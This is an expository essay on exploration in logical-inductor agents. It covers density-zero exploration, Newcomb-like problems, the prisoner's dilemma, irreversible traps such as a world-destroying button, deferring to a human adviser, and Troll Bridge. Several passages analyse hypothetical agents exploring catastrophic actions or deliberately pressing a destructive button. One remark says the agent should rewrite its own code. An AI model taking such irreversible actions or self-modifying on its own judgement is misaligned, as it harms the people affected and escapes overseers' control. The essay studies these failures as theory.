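Day 1,024 is 1,024th among all days and 512th among even days, but only 10th among powers of two, so the powers of two contribute most despite their small weight. On day 1,048,576, the 20th power of two, they contribute 0.0005, nearly 600 times as much as the other two sets combined.

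The agent explores enough on every infinite set X in the list. On the kth day in X, the exploration rate is at least p(X)/k, because the other sets can only add to it. The rates over all days in X therefore add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite however small p(X) is. If the tosses are independent, the agent explores on infinitely many days in X with probability 1.

The exploration rate also tends to zero. To show that it eventually stays below 0.01, for example, we can choose finitely many sets whose weights add up to at least 0.995. The remaining sets have a total weight of at most 0.005, and no X_n is greater than 1, so together they never contribute more than 0.005. Once every chosen set has either run out of members or passed its 200th, X_n stays below 1/200 = 0.005 for each of them, so their weighted sum is also below 0.005 and the total is below 0.01. The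 same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01. The share of days on which the agent explores therefore tends to zero, which is why the method is called "density-zero exploration".

This exploration rate tends to zero, just like the thresholds that the three traders could defeat, but no trader can compute it in time. If one could, it would find the first day on which the rate is below 1/2, the next on which it is below 1/4, and so on. Those days would form an infinite, efficiently computable set on which the rates add up to less than 1. This is impossible, because the rates have an infinite sum on every infinite, efficiently computable set of days. The agent can compute the rate to any accuracy it needs because it has far more time than the traders.

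The construction covers only sets of days that a program can pick out without looking at the market, but traders can also choose days by watching prices. Suppose a trader picks a day when the price of "the agent explores today" falls below 1/2, a later day when it falls below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The exploration rate tends to zero, so the price does too, and the trader picks infinitely many days. But the agent can explore on only finitely many of them. Otherwise, a trader could buy one share of the exploration sentence on each chosen day, spend at most $1 in total and collect $1 every time the agent explored. (Real traders would need soft thresholds and would buy fractions of shares, but the argument is much the same.) Because the agent explores on so few of these days, an enforcing trader that bets on them has bounded losses. With a fixed ε, the price stays close to ε, so a trader cannot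 pick infinitely many days this way.

### How long the guarantee takes

Density-zero exploration can take a very long time to reach a sparse set. If the powers of two have weight 0.01, their term produces one expected exploration only when 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k reaches 100. That sum grows like the natural logarithm of k, so this takes about 10^43 powers of two. A fixed rate of 0.02 would produce one expected exploration after fifty powers of two.

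A weight of 0.01 is also high. If each extra bit of program length halves a set's weight, a set that needs a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million. The number of members needed for one expected exploration then has more than 400,000 digits.

Much of this delay comes from the choice of 1/k. Both proofs would still work if X_n were 1/√k, which also tends to zero and has an infinite sum. It would then take about 2,600 powers of two to produce one expected exploration, instead of 10^43. However, exploration would also be more frequent on ordinary days. A weight of 0.5 on the set of all days would lead to about 1,000 explorations in the first million days, compared with about 7 under the original formula.

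*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a different kind of agent, which meets the same two demands by giving allowances to the hypotheses it tests about how to act. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision from accounts that the agent tops up with these small allowances. Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total allowance over time, while the average total allowance per day must tend to zero. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) on day n.

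Here a hypothesis that is active only on powers of two can save its allowance between them. Hypothesis number 10 receives 0.01/n on day n. By about day 10^43 this adds up to 1, enough to cover the loss from promising the maximum reward once and getting nothing. Only about 143 powers of two have passed by then, whereas the exploration formula with 1/k needed 10^43 of them.

### When outcomes take a long time to arrive

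An agent with a real coin is certain to explore infinitely often if its tosses are independent and the rates have an infinite sum. For an agent that relies on the exploration clause, the proof that it explores infinitely often again depends on a trader that would profit if the agent stopped exploring. Appel's *a difficulty with density zero exploration* describes a problem with this proof.

With a threshold of 1/n, this trader could sell one share of the exploration sentence on each day n after the last exploration, for at least $1/n. Its income would grow like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, without limit. But its possible losses must stay bounded, and each unsettled sale could cost it nearly $1.

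Suppose the outcome of day n becomes public on day 2n. After selling every day up to day 1,000, the trader has earned only about $7.50, while 500 of its sales are still unsettled and could cost it nearly $500, and its possible losses keep growing after that. If it waits for each sale to settle before making the next, it sells on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its total income never reaches $2. Either way, it doesn't exploit the market, so the proof fails.

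With a fixed ε, the trader could afford to wait for settlement, because its income per sale would not shrink in the meantime.

Appel later concluded that this isn't really an issue if one more condition holds. The set of days on which the agent should explore must contain an infinite, efficiently computable subset with what Garrabrant and colleagues call good feedback, meaning that each outcome is known before the next day in the subset arrives. It is then enough to show that the agent explores infinitely often on the subset, since those days also belong to the larger set.

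The powers of two are such a subset if the outcome of day n arrives on day 2n. With a threshold of 1/n, selling on those days brought in less than $2. But under density-zero exploration, the powers of two have their own term, and if its weight is 0.01, the threshold on the kth power is at least 0.01/k. If the agent stopped exploring on these days, a trader could sell one share on each and never have more than one sale unsettled. The trader's income would grow without limit, like 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the agent must keep exploring on the powers of two.

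If the agent and its environment are entirely computations, a suitable subset always exists. A trader can build one by starting with any day in the original set, running the deductive process until it publishes that day's outcome, and counting the steps this takes. It then picks a day from the original set whose number is larger than both the publication date and the step count, and repeats. Each new day is late enough for the trader to finish the earlier calculations. The condition could fail if outcomes reached the agent from outside, after delays that no program can bound.

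## What the exploring agent does in Newcomb-like problems

In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent does, and an agent that keeps exploring eventually takes the better action almost every day. In a Newcomb-like problem, the payoff also depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. Whether exploration still leads to good choices depends on whether the predictor can tell when the agent is about to explore.

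### When the predictor is the agent's own inductor

Garrabrant gives an example that keeps the agent with the exploration clause and changes only its payoff:

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still earns slightly more by taking the 10, but it earns much more if the inductor expects it to take the 5. Garrabrant calls this "basically Newcomb's problem", in which the predictor has exactly the agent's beliefs. Taking the 5 corresponds to taking one box, and taking the 10 corresponds to taking both.

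Let ε be 0.01. If the agent takes the 5 except when it explores, the price of "A_n = 5" is about 0.99. If it takes the 10 except when it explores, the price is about 0.01. The payoffs are:

| | Inductor expects the 5 (price 0.99) | Inductor expects the 10 (price 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 5 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Agent takes the 10 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

The 10 pays 0.005 more in both columns. Suppose the agent starts out taking the 5. On about one day in a hundred it explores the 10 and earns 0.109 instead of 0.104. Once the inductor learns this, the agent switches to the 10. The inductor then learns to expect the 10, and the payoff drops to 0.011. From then on, the agent explores the 5 on about one day in a hundred and earns only 0.006 on those days, so it sees no reason to switch back. It earns about 0.011 a day forever, although it would have earned about 0.104 if it had kept taking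 the 5.

Because the agent explores, its conditional expectations are accurate in the limit. If p is today's price of "A_n = 5", then

E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) ≈ (5 + 100p)/1000 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) ≈ (10 + 100p)/1000.

The same p appears in both, so the 10 wins by 0.005 whatever p is. (Strictly speaking, exploring the 5 shows that p is just below ε, but p is always so close to ε that this changes the expected payoff by practically nothing.)

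The agent doesn't go back to the 5, even though its history shows that it did better on average when it took the 5. Suppose it spent 1,000 days mostly taking the 5 and then 1,000 days mostly taking the 10, exploring ten times in each period. Over all 2,000 days, the average reward was 0.103 for taking the 5 and 0.012 for taking the 10. An agent that looked only at these averages would go back to the 5, but the inductor also knows each day's price, and among days with the same price, taking the 10 always gave a higher reward.

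### What an unforeseen exploration can show

Garrabrant points out that the agent can now take any action either because the comparison favours it or because the exploration clause fires. These can differ in how predictable they make the action, and most of the payoff here comes from being predictable. Exploring the 5 shows what happens when the agent takes the 5 while the inductor predicts the 10, but it gives no information about what would happen if the agent regularly took the 5 and the inductor predicted it.

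To compare habits instead of single actions, suppose the agent takes the 5 on a proportion p of days and the price matches that proportion. Its average payoff is

(5p + 10(1 − p) + 100p)/1000 = (10 + 95p)/1000,

which rises from 0.010 when the agent never takes the 5 to 0.105 when it always does. So making the 5 more frequent raises the average, even though every single switch from the 10 to the 5, at a fixed price, costs 0.005.

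Demski and Garrabrant describe the same gap with an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. Stealing as a rare random exploration might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But stealing regularly is a bad idea, because the interviewer would see that the applicant is untrustworthy.

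The error can also make an action look better than it is. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks well worth the extra travel time. But once many such cars are on the road and drivers know they are timid, they get cut off more often. Careful driving then takes longer than the experiment suggested and loses some of its safety benefit.

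Bell and colleagues studied learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their model, the environment can respond to the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions (its policy), but not to the random draw that selects the action. They proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, the limit must be what decision theorists call a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one, given that it follows that policy.

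In one version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box contains 10 equals the probability that the agent takes one box, and taking both boxes adds 5. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. Only taking both is ratifiable, since an agent that always took one box could earn 5 more on any one occasion by taking both. So the learner can't converge to the better policy of always taking one box.

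Without the guarantee of endless exploration, Bell and colleagues could prove only a weaker condition, which compares the actions the policy actually takes with each other. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. Continued exploration of the second box is therefore what rules out one-boxing.

Logical inductors show the same effect. Suppose Garrabrant's original agent, which has no exploration clause, faces the new payoff, and an enforcing trader holds the agent's expectation for the 10 near 0. The agent takes the 5 every day, so the price of "A_n = 5" is close to 1 and the agent earns about 0.105. The trader that halved its payoff in the five-and-ten problem now makes it earn more than nine times as much as the exploring agent. The agent is just lucky, because its belief about the 10 is still false.

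In some other Newcomb-like problems, the exploring agent does as well as any agent could. One example is Death in Damascus, in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he expects the traveller to choose. Bell and colleagues note that choosing each city with probability one half is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. If Death uses the agent's own inductor, we can set the payoff for each city equal to the price of the agent choosing the other one. The agent then picks the city with the lower price, like the program that does the opposite of its own forecast, so both prices tend to one half and the agent's payoff is about one half a day. No other way of dividing the days between the cities does better, because choosing Damascus on a proportion p of days, when the prices match those frequencies, gives an average payoff of 2p(1 − p), which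 is at most one half.

### An imitator in the prisoner's dilemma

Garrabrant applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent tries to imitate the agent and is about as powerful as the agent. It cooperates when it expects the agent to cooperate, and it can't foresee exploration. With one standard choice of numbers, the agent's payoffs are:

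| | Opponent expects cooperation, so it cooperates | Opponent expects defection, so it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the agent starts out cooperating, so the opponent cooperates too. When the agent explores defection, the opponent doesn't predict it, and the agent earns 1 instead of 0.6, so it learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and defects as well, and the agent's payoff falls to 0.2. If the agent now explores cooperation, the opponent still defects and the agent earns 0. So it keeps defecting and earns about 0.2 a day instead of about 0.6.

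The opponent punishes the agent's new habit, but the agent never learns to connect the punishment with its choice. On any given day, the opponent expects the same thing whether or not the agent happens to explore, so the agent treats that expectation as independent of its choice.

*Predictable Exploration* describes a slightly more generous imitator called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability a little above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. When two NicerBots play each other, each one's extra probability raises the other's estimate, which pushes both towards full cooperation. An exploring agent based on a logical inductor still defects against NicerBot. If the agent cooperates on 1% of days and NicerBot adds 5 percentage points, NicerBot cooperates with probability 0.06. The agent then earns an average of 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036 on days when it explores cooperation,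 and 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.2 = 0.248 on days when it defects.

When the opponent is an exact copy of the agent rather than an imitator, what the agent learns depends on whether the two explore together. If both run the same program on the same input, they always explore the same action at the same time. Exploring defection then earns 0.2 and exploring cooperation earns 0.6, so the agent learns to cooperate. But if the two copies explore by tossing separate coins, an explored defection usually meets cooperation, and both learn to defect. Bell and colleagues have a matching result for symmetric games in which the opponent follows the same policy but makes its own random draws. In these games, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that neither player could gain by changing policy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets this condition.

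### A predictor that foresees exploration

Now replace the agent's own price in the payoff with the price given by a much more powerful inductor, Q:

U_n = (A_n + 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

This predictor has enough time to compute the agent's day-n prices and check which side of ε they fall on, which determines whether the agent is about to explore. (Garrabrant introduces it as part of a harder problem, in which the agent also has a bit that the predictor lacks.) Its price for "A_n = 5" is close to 1 when the agent takes the 5 and close to 0 when it takes the 10. So taking the 5 yields (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, and taking the 10 yields (10 + 0)/1000 = 0.010.

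An agent that mostly takes the 10 now earns about ten times its usual payoff whenever it explores the 5. It learns to take the 5, and exploring the 10 then confirms that the 10 is worse. (At this point Garrabrant writes that the agent would converge to the 10. This must be a slip, because the same sentence explains that the predictor rewards exploring the 5 and punishes exploring the 10.)

Every habit yields the same average with this stronger predictor as with the agent's own inductor. An agent that takes the 5 on a proportion p of days earns 0.105 on those days and 0.010 on the rest, which again averages (10 + 95p)/1000. The predictors differ in which days bring the reward. When the predictor is the agent's own inductor, a habit of taking the 5 is rewarded through a higher price on every day, including days when the agent takes the 10. With the stronger predictor, the reward comes only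 on days when the agent takes the 5. Exploration compares days on which the agent takes different actions, so it can detect the reward only with the stronger predictor.

If the predictor is weaker than the agent, the outcome is the same as when the predictor is the agent's own inductor. Decision theorists call this type of problem Agent Simulates Predictor, because the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before acting. In the version in *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018), the agent receives $1,000,000 times the previous day's price for its taking one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both. It can look up that price, so it sees that taking both adds $1,000. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) says that exploration fails in such problems because the predictor can't tell when the agent explores.

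These weaker predictors can still be accurate. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski (2017) considers a predictor that uses an early state of the inductor, and notes that if the agent settles on one action, the predictor eventually predicts it correctly. With ε = 0.01, a predictor that always names the agent's usual action is right on about 99% of days. In the standard Newcomb's problem, that accuracy would easily justify taking one box under evidential decision theory. Here, though, the errors all fall on the days when the agent explores, the only days on which it could learn what the other action leads to.

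### How much foresight is enough

A predictor might also foresee some explorations and miss others. Let q₅ be its average probability for the 5 on days when the agent takes the 5, let q₁₀ be its average probability for the 5 on days when the agent takes the 10, and let d = q₅ − q₁₀. In Garrabrant's problem, the advantage of the 5 over the 10 is then

(5 + 100q₅)/1000 − (10 + 100q₁₀)/1000 = (100d − 5)/1000.

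The agent therefore learns to take the 5 when 100d is greater than 5, that is, when d is above 0.05. The value of d is practically 0 when the predictor is the agent's own inductor and practically 1 when the predictor foresees every exploration.

Suppose the agent usually takes the 10 but explores by taking the 5 on 1% of days. The predictor gets advance warning of some of these explorations. When it has a warning, it gives the 5 a probability of 1. Otherwise, it gives the 5 the correct probability given no warning.

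| Share of explorations foreseen | d | Payoff of the 5 | Payoff of the 10 | What the agent learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0060 | 0.0110 | the 10 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.0080 | 0.0110 | the 10 |
| 10% | 0.099 | 0.0158 | 0.0109 | the 5 |
| All | 1 | 0.1050 | 0.0100 | the 5 |

The agent's habit changes even if the predictor foresees only one exploration in ten, because the reward for being expected to take the 5 is much larger than the 5 units the agent gives up by taking it. The new habit of taking the 5 also lasts, because if the predictor foresees one in ten of the agent's explorations of the 10, taking the 5 yields about 0.104 and taking the 10 yields about 0.099.

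However, d may depend on the agent's current habit. For example, a predictor might foresee a tenth of the explorations when the agent usually takes the 5, but only a fiftieth when it usually takes the 10. Then 100d is about 10 in the first case and about 2 in the second, so either habit sustains itself. The agent's long-run habit therefore depends on its initial one, even though it explores forever.

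If the predictor is right with probability a whichever action the agent takes, then d = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The agent learns the 5 in Garrabrant's problem when a is above 52.5%. With the usual sums of $1 million and $1,000, d has to exceed 0.001, so a has to exceed 50.05%, the same threshold at which evidential decision theory takes one box. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating earns 0.6a and defecting earns (1 − a) + 0.2a, so cooperating earns more only if the imitator is right more than 5/7 of the time (about 71%). In each case, the predictor needs this accuracy on exploration days too, not just on average.

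In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) found a threshold of the same form for an agent that compares whole policies. In their Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy and predicts its choice with accuracy a, which ranges from 50% (random guessing) to 100%. Taking only the opaque box is the best policy when a is above 55%, which matches the condition 10 × (2a − 1) > 1. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, their agent consistently chose the best policy on each side of this threshold.

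That agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. An agent that had to learn the value of each action by exploring would take both boxes at every accuracy level, even 100%. The predictor in this problem sees only the policy, so for a given policy its prediction is independent of the action the agent draws, and d is 0.

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its control, and should assume less control over other agents the less similar they are to it. They leave open how this would work. An exploring agent in effect uses d to measure control, which gives odd results. It treats an exact copy that explores at the same moments as fully under its control, but a copy that uses a separate coin to decide when to explore as not under its control at all, even though the two copies reason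 in the same way.

### Whether taking the 10 is a mistake

The exploring agent earns about 0.011 a day in Garrabrant's problem, while a one-line program that always takes the 5 earns about 0.105. Garrabrant considers these low earnings a larger problem with exploration than the risk of a disastrous random action.

One can reply that the agent chooses correctly every day. The inductor sets its price before the agent acts, so the agent can't change it. Taking the 10 adds 0.005 whatever the price is, so the agent would never have earned more by taking the 5. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the 10.

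Evidential decision theory also recommends the 10. Unlike the person in the usual Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant's agent has already read the prediction, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. This resembles the version of the problem with two transparent boxes. Defenders of evidential decision theory have used a similar argument, the tickle defence, to show that agents who know their own inclinations well enough will often choose as causal decision theory recommends.

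Bell and colleagues note that philosophers also disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Those who think so can approve of the agent's habit of taking the 10, since it is the only ratifiable policy. Those who judge a policy by what it earns will point out that the highest-earning policy is ratifiable in Death in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem.

Much of this disagreement disappears when we ask which program to run. The inductor's prices depend on the agent's code, so a programmer who replaces the exploring agent with one that always takes the 5 causes the price of "A_n = 5" to rise. The programmer should make this replacement whether they accept causal or evidential decision theory. The agent should make it too if it can rewrite its own code for all later days, because it would gain about 0.094 a day. So even if taking the 10 is the right action on each day, the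 exploring agent is a bad design for this problem.

The agent can't discover this by exploring single actions at unpredictable moments. It would have to try out a habit, or at least explore in a way the predictor can foresee. In Newcomb's problem, that would be enough for it to learn the benefit of taking the 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, *Predictable Exploration* warns that an agent that predictably cooperates may lead the other player to defect. If the opponent maximizes its own payoff instead of imitating the agent, it will defect whenever it predicts that the agent will cooperate, and the agent will again learn to defect.

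## When exploration does harm

In the problems so far, the agent loses at most part of one day's payoff each time it explores. But some mistakes are permanent. Appel's *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If such an action is available, an agent that never stops exploring will eventually take it. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski makes the same point about a button that destroys the world.

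### Actions that the agent can't undo

Suppose the agent has an independent 1% chance each day of pressing such a button to explore. Its chance of getting through 500 days without pressing it is below 1%. Lowering the exploration rate to 1/n on day n only delays the disaster. An agent that has survived 1,000 days then has a 1,000/N chance of surviving to day N, which is 0.1% for day one million and tends to zero as N grows.

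If an agent explores by independent random tosses, it has some chance of never pressing the fatal button only if the exploration rates have a finite sum. With a rate of 2^(−n) on the nth toss, that chance is about 29%. But such rates also give an enforcing trader a chance of never having to pay. So no sequence of rates both guarantees that the trader goes bankrupt and leaves the agent a chance of never pressing the button.

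Exploring a fatal action also doesn't benefit the agent. Trying the 10 once helps it choose better on later days, but after a fatal action it has no later choices to improve.

This loss doesn't show up in Garrabrant's setting because each day is scored separately. Demski notes that the agent is supposed to care only about the current decision, not the total over the sequence. Suppose the ordinary action yields 0.5 a day, while pressing a button yields 0.6 that day and reduces every later payoff to 0. Over 1,000 days, never pressing the button yields 500, while pressing it on the first day yields 0.6. An agent that correctly estimates today's payoffs and compares only those will press the button deliberately.

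The agent's record afterwards looks perfect because every action now yields 0. Whatever the agent does is the best choice available that day, so the share of days on which it makes a mistake is zero. Appel concludes that a setting for studying such traps needs a cumulative score.

### Exploring when the information is worth the risk

An agent whose score accumulates over time can have a reason to explore without a special clause requiring it. Appel proposes that the agent should try an action only if it believes the action isn't an irreversible trap and expects the information to raise its score by more than the experiment lowers it. The idealised agent AIXI already behaves this way.

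For example, let a familiar action pay 0.5 a day. An unfamiliar one pays 1 every day with probability g. With probability t it is a trap, which pays nothing and reduces all later payoffs to 0. Otherwise it is harmless but pays nothing. An agent with T days left can try the new action once and then keep to whichever is better, for an expected total of

gT + (1 − g − t)(T − 1)/2.

This exceeds the T/2 from the familiar action only if g is greater than t and T is greater than (1 − g − t)/(g − t). If g is 0.2 and there is no risk of a trap (t = 0), the experiment is worthwhile when more than four days remain. If t is 0.1, the agent needs more than seven days. If t is 0.2 or higher, it should never try the new action, however many days remain.

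The weakness of this method is that it depends entirely on the agent's initial beliefs about traps. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), show how badly wrong those beliefs can be. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once AIXI deviates. They then build a "dogmatic prior" that gives this environment weight 1/2 and AIXI's ordinary beliefs weight ε/2, where ε is any small positive number (not the exploration rate here).

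As long as AIXI obeys the policy, both parts of the prior predict its observations equally well, so no evidence shifts their weights. With ε = 0.01, the weights stay at 100 to 1. AIXI therefore expects at most about 1% of the maximum reward from deviating, and it keeps obeying unless it expects even less from the policy. Appel admits that forced exploration would fix this failure.

Appel nevertheless expects such fears to matter little in practice, because real traps usually leave evidence elsewhere. People can learn about the dangers of nuclear war from small tests and modelling, and can look for unusual physics at lower energies than a dangerous particle accelerator would reach. A world with an extra physical law that punishes one action and has no other observable effect is more complicated to describe, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it less weight. This helps an agent with a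 reasonable prior, but not one with Leike and Hutter's prior, which gives such a world half the weight from the start.

A commenter on Appel's essay thought that this underestimated the problem. A simple hypothesis might predict well until a critical moment and then mislead the agent, so earlier evidence wouldn't expose it. The commenter also argued that what counts as a trap depends on how the uncertainty is divided up. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and hell with probability 30%, while B leads to each with probability 50%. If these chances are part of a single environment, A is the better gamble. If they reflect uncertainty about which of several deterministic environments is real, A is a trap in some of them. The commenter concluded that designers can't promise an agent that avoids every trap, but can aim for one that acts optimally given the designers' beliefs.

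Demski also prefers exploring for the value of information to forced exploration, and accepts that this weakens what one can prove. To guarantee learning, one would have to assume something like an environment without traps and an agent that is nearly certain there are none. Demski hopes for a stronger theorem showing that the agent explores enough unless it believes an action is dangerous.

### Asking an adviser

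Appel also suggests letting the agent defer to a human when it suspects a trap. In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent does this and learns from what the human chooses. If the human takes an action the agent suspected and nothing terrible happens, the agent can drop that suspicion without having taken the risk on its own judgement. Eventually it can learn to choose better than the human.

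Deferring to a human addresses the dogmatic prior directly, because the human's choices can break the pattern that the prior deters AIXI from leaving. It also helps with hypotheses that turn misleading at a critical moment, since the agent can defer at that moment. However, a supervisor who doesn't know what the button does may press it too. As Demski notes, the supervisor needs good information about traps.

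### Learning from simpler agents

Another commenter on *Musings on Exploration* questioned whether an agent needs to take many risks itself. An inductor can learn from smaller computations that resemble the agent's decision. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the five-and-ten problem, and see how the smaller agent's action affects its payoff. Each agent in a family of such agents has some chance of exploring disastrously, but most won't.

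Appel granted that this lets an agent learn faster than it might seem, but replied that it doesn't make the agent explore less. The standard exploration clause makes the agent keep exploring forever, no matter what it has learned or from whom.

The commenter's picture works best if each day's agent is a separate program in a separate world. With ε = 0.01, about one world in a hundred is lost, and the others benefit from what its inhabitants learned. If instead one agent makes all the decisions in a single world, one fatal exploration ends the whole sequence.

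### Troll Bridge

Exploration can also do harm without any irreversible action, if the environment treats an exploratory action differently from a deliberate one. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent can stay where it is for a payoff of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. If the agent crosses because its exploration clause fired, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0. The troll must foresee exploration, like the more powerful predictor in Newcomb's problem, but its foresight keeps the agent from learning the better action, while the predictor's helped the agent learn it.

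Suppose the agent crosses deliberately on a share q of days and by exploration on a share ε. Only the deliberate crossings pay, so crossing earns an average of

q / (q + ε).

This exceeds 0.5 only if q is greater than ε. For ε = 0.01, the averages are:

| Share of days with a deliberate crossing (q) | Average payoff of crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 |
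| 0.50 | 0.98 |

An agent that starts at q = 0 never learns to cross. It crosses only when exploring, so every crossing yields 0 and confirms that staying is better. It earns about 0.495 a day, while a program that always crosses earns 1. Exploring more often doesn't help, since it only adds more explosions to the record.

(The average matters if the inductor can't tell the two kinds of crossing apart beforehand. If it can predict which action the comparison of expectations will favour, it learns that crossing pays 0 on days when the comparison favours staying and 1 on days when it favours crossing. Either habit then confirms itself.)

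In the toy market, exploration now enriches the wrong traders. Suppose the traders who believe in crossing hold $40 of the $100, so the expectation for crossing starts at 0.40, and everyone stakes a tenth of their wealth each day. Each exploration costs the believers a tenth of their money. Seven explorations, which were enough to correct the price of the 10 in the five-and-ten problem, reduce the expectation for crossing here to about 0.19.

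### A proof that stops the agent from crossing

So far, an agent that starts out crossing does well. It crosses on most days and earns 1 each time, and when it explores, it almost always stays. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat, argues that an agent using a logical inductor will eventually stop crossing, once the inductor takes account of a certain proof. The agent may cross successfully for a long time before this happens.

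The proof resembles the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses today, its payoff is 0".

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of X. It then expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so its comparison favours staying.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0, so X is true.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore does have a proof.
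5. Once the agent relies on this proof, it crosses only when it explores.

(Demski's troll also blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent. This covers the case in which the agent has proofs of contradictory payoffs.)

From then on, every crossing does end in an explosion, so the agent never sees evidence against its conclusion. It refuses to cross however small the possible loss, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion. In one of Demski's versions, the agent refuses even though a safe crossing is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −0.000001.

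Demski regards this reasoning as circular. The agent's only reason for never crossing except when it explores is that it expects crossing to go badly, and its only reason for expecting this is that it never crosses except when it explores. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players give up their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest. When a commenter questioned this, Demski conceded that a player with independent grounds for thinking a move foolish may reasonably expect more foolish moves to follow. The mistake is to call the move foolish solely because of the moves expected to follow it, while expecting those moves to be bad solely because this one is foolish.

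### Whether the problem is fair

Appel considers Troll Bridge unfair because the troll punishes experimentation itself. Randomized trials work because a treatment affects people who receive it by lot in the same way as anyone else who receives it. Appel argues that one shouldn't demand optimal behaviour when this condition fails. A suitable troll could defeat most other methods of exploration too. If an agent tries actions because it overestimates the ones it hasn't taken, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that mechanism is active. If an agent adds a bonus for information to each action's expected payoff, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. Even a person might learn to avoid a bridge that blew up whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

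Demski largely agrees about agents that learn only from rewards and don't reason about proofs. Such an agent may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic, but it will cross if it starts out optimistic. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this version unfair and proposes two tests for a more serious version. The agent must refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could cross safely if it chose to. A version in which the troll also punished anyone without a record of successful crossings would pass the first test but fail the second, because no agent could ever build such a record.

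Appel's objection therefore works against the simple version, in which experience misleads a pessimist, but it is weaker against the proof. An agent that has crossed safely for 10,000 days doesn't need another experiment. It stops because of its own reasoning, even though the troll would let it keep crossing.

Whether this happens to a logical inductor depends on how strongly proofs move its prices, according to Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018). Demski's 2019 post omits the proof for inductors, and abramdemski cautions that the earlier sketch was not checked in detail. In the standard algorithm, each trader's budget limits what it can lose under the truth assignments that remain possible. Once the deductive process has published a proof of X, buying X can't lose money under any of them, so even a poor trader can buy an enormous number of shares. That trader can outweigh a rich one whose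 trades favor crossing, so the agent acts on X once X has a proof, as the argument requires.

Appel adds that the same loophole invalidates the usual argument that different inductors may settle on different actions in the five-and-ten problem. If a proof that the 10 pays more is already public, a small trader can use it to overwhelm an enforcing trader. The loophole requires a published proof, so it doesn't help when the payoff depends on a program too slow to run in time.

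To block the argument in Troll Bridge, Appel limited how many shares each trader can buy at once and gave a large budget to an enforcing trader that bets on crossing. This trader starts buying contracts on crossing when they cost less than 51 cents, and the price can't fall below 50.5 cents until it has spent its whole budget. Since staying pays 0.5, the agent keeps crossing. The trader can afford to keep buying because nearly all its contracts pay $1.

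The modified market no longer meets the logical induction criterion, because a trader could exploit it with rapidly growing bets on sentences that the deductive process has already settled. But Appel found that every theorem in the original logical induction paper still holds for it. The argument that the agent keeps crossing relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and on the assumption that news of explosions doesn't arrive sooner than news of safe crossings. Appel called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution not to use exploration steps.

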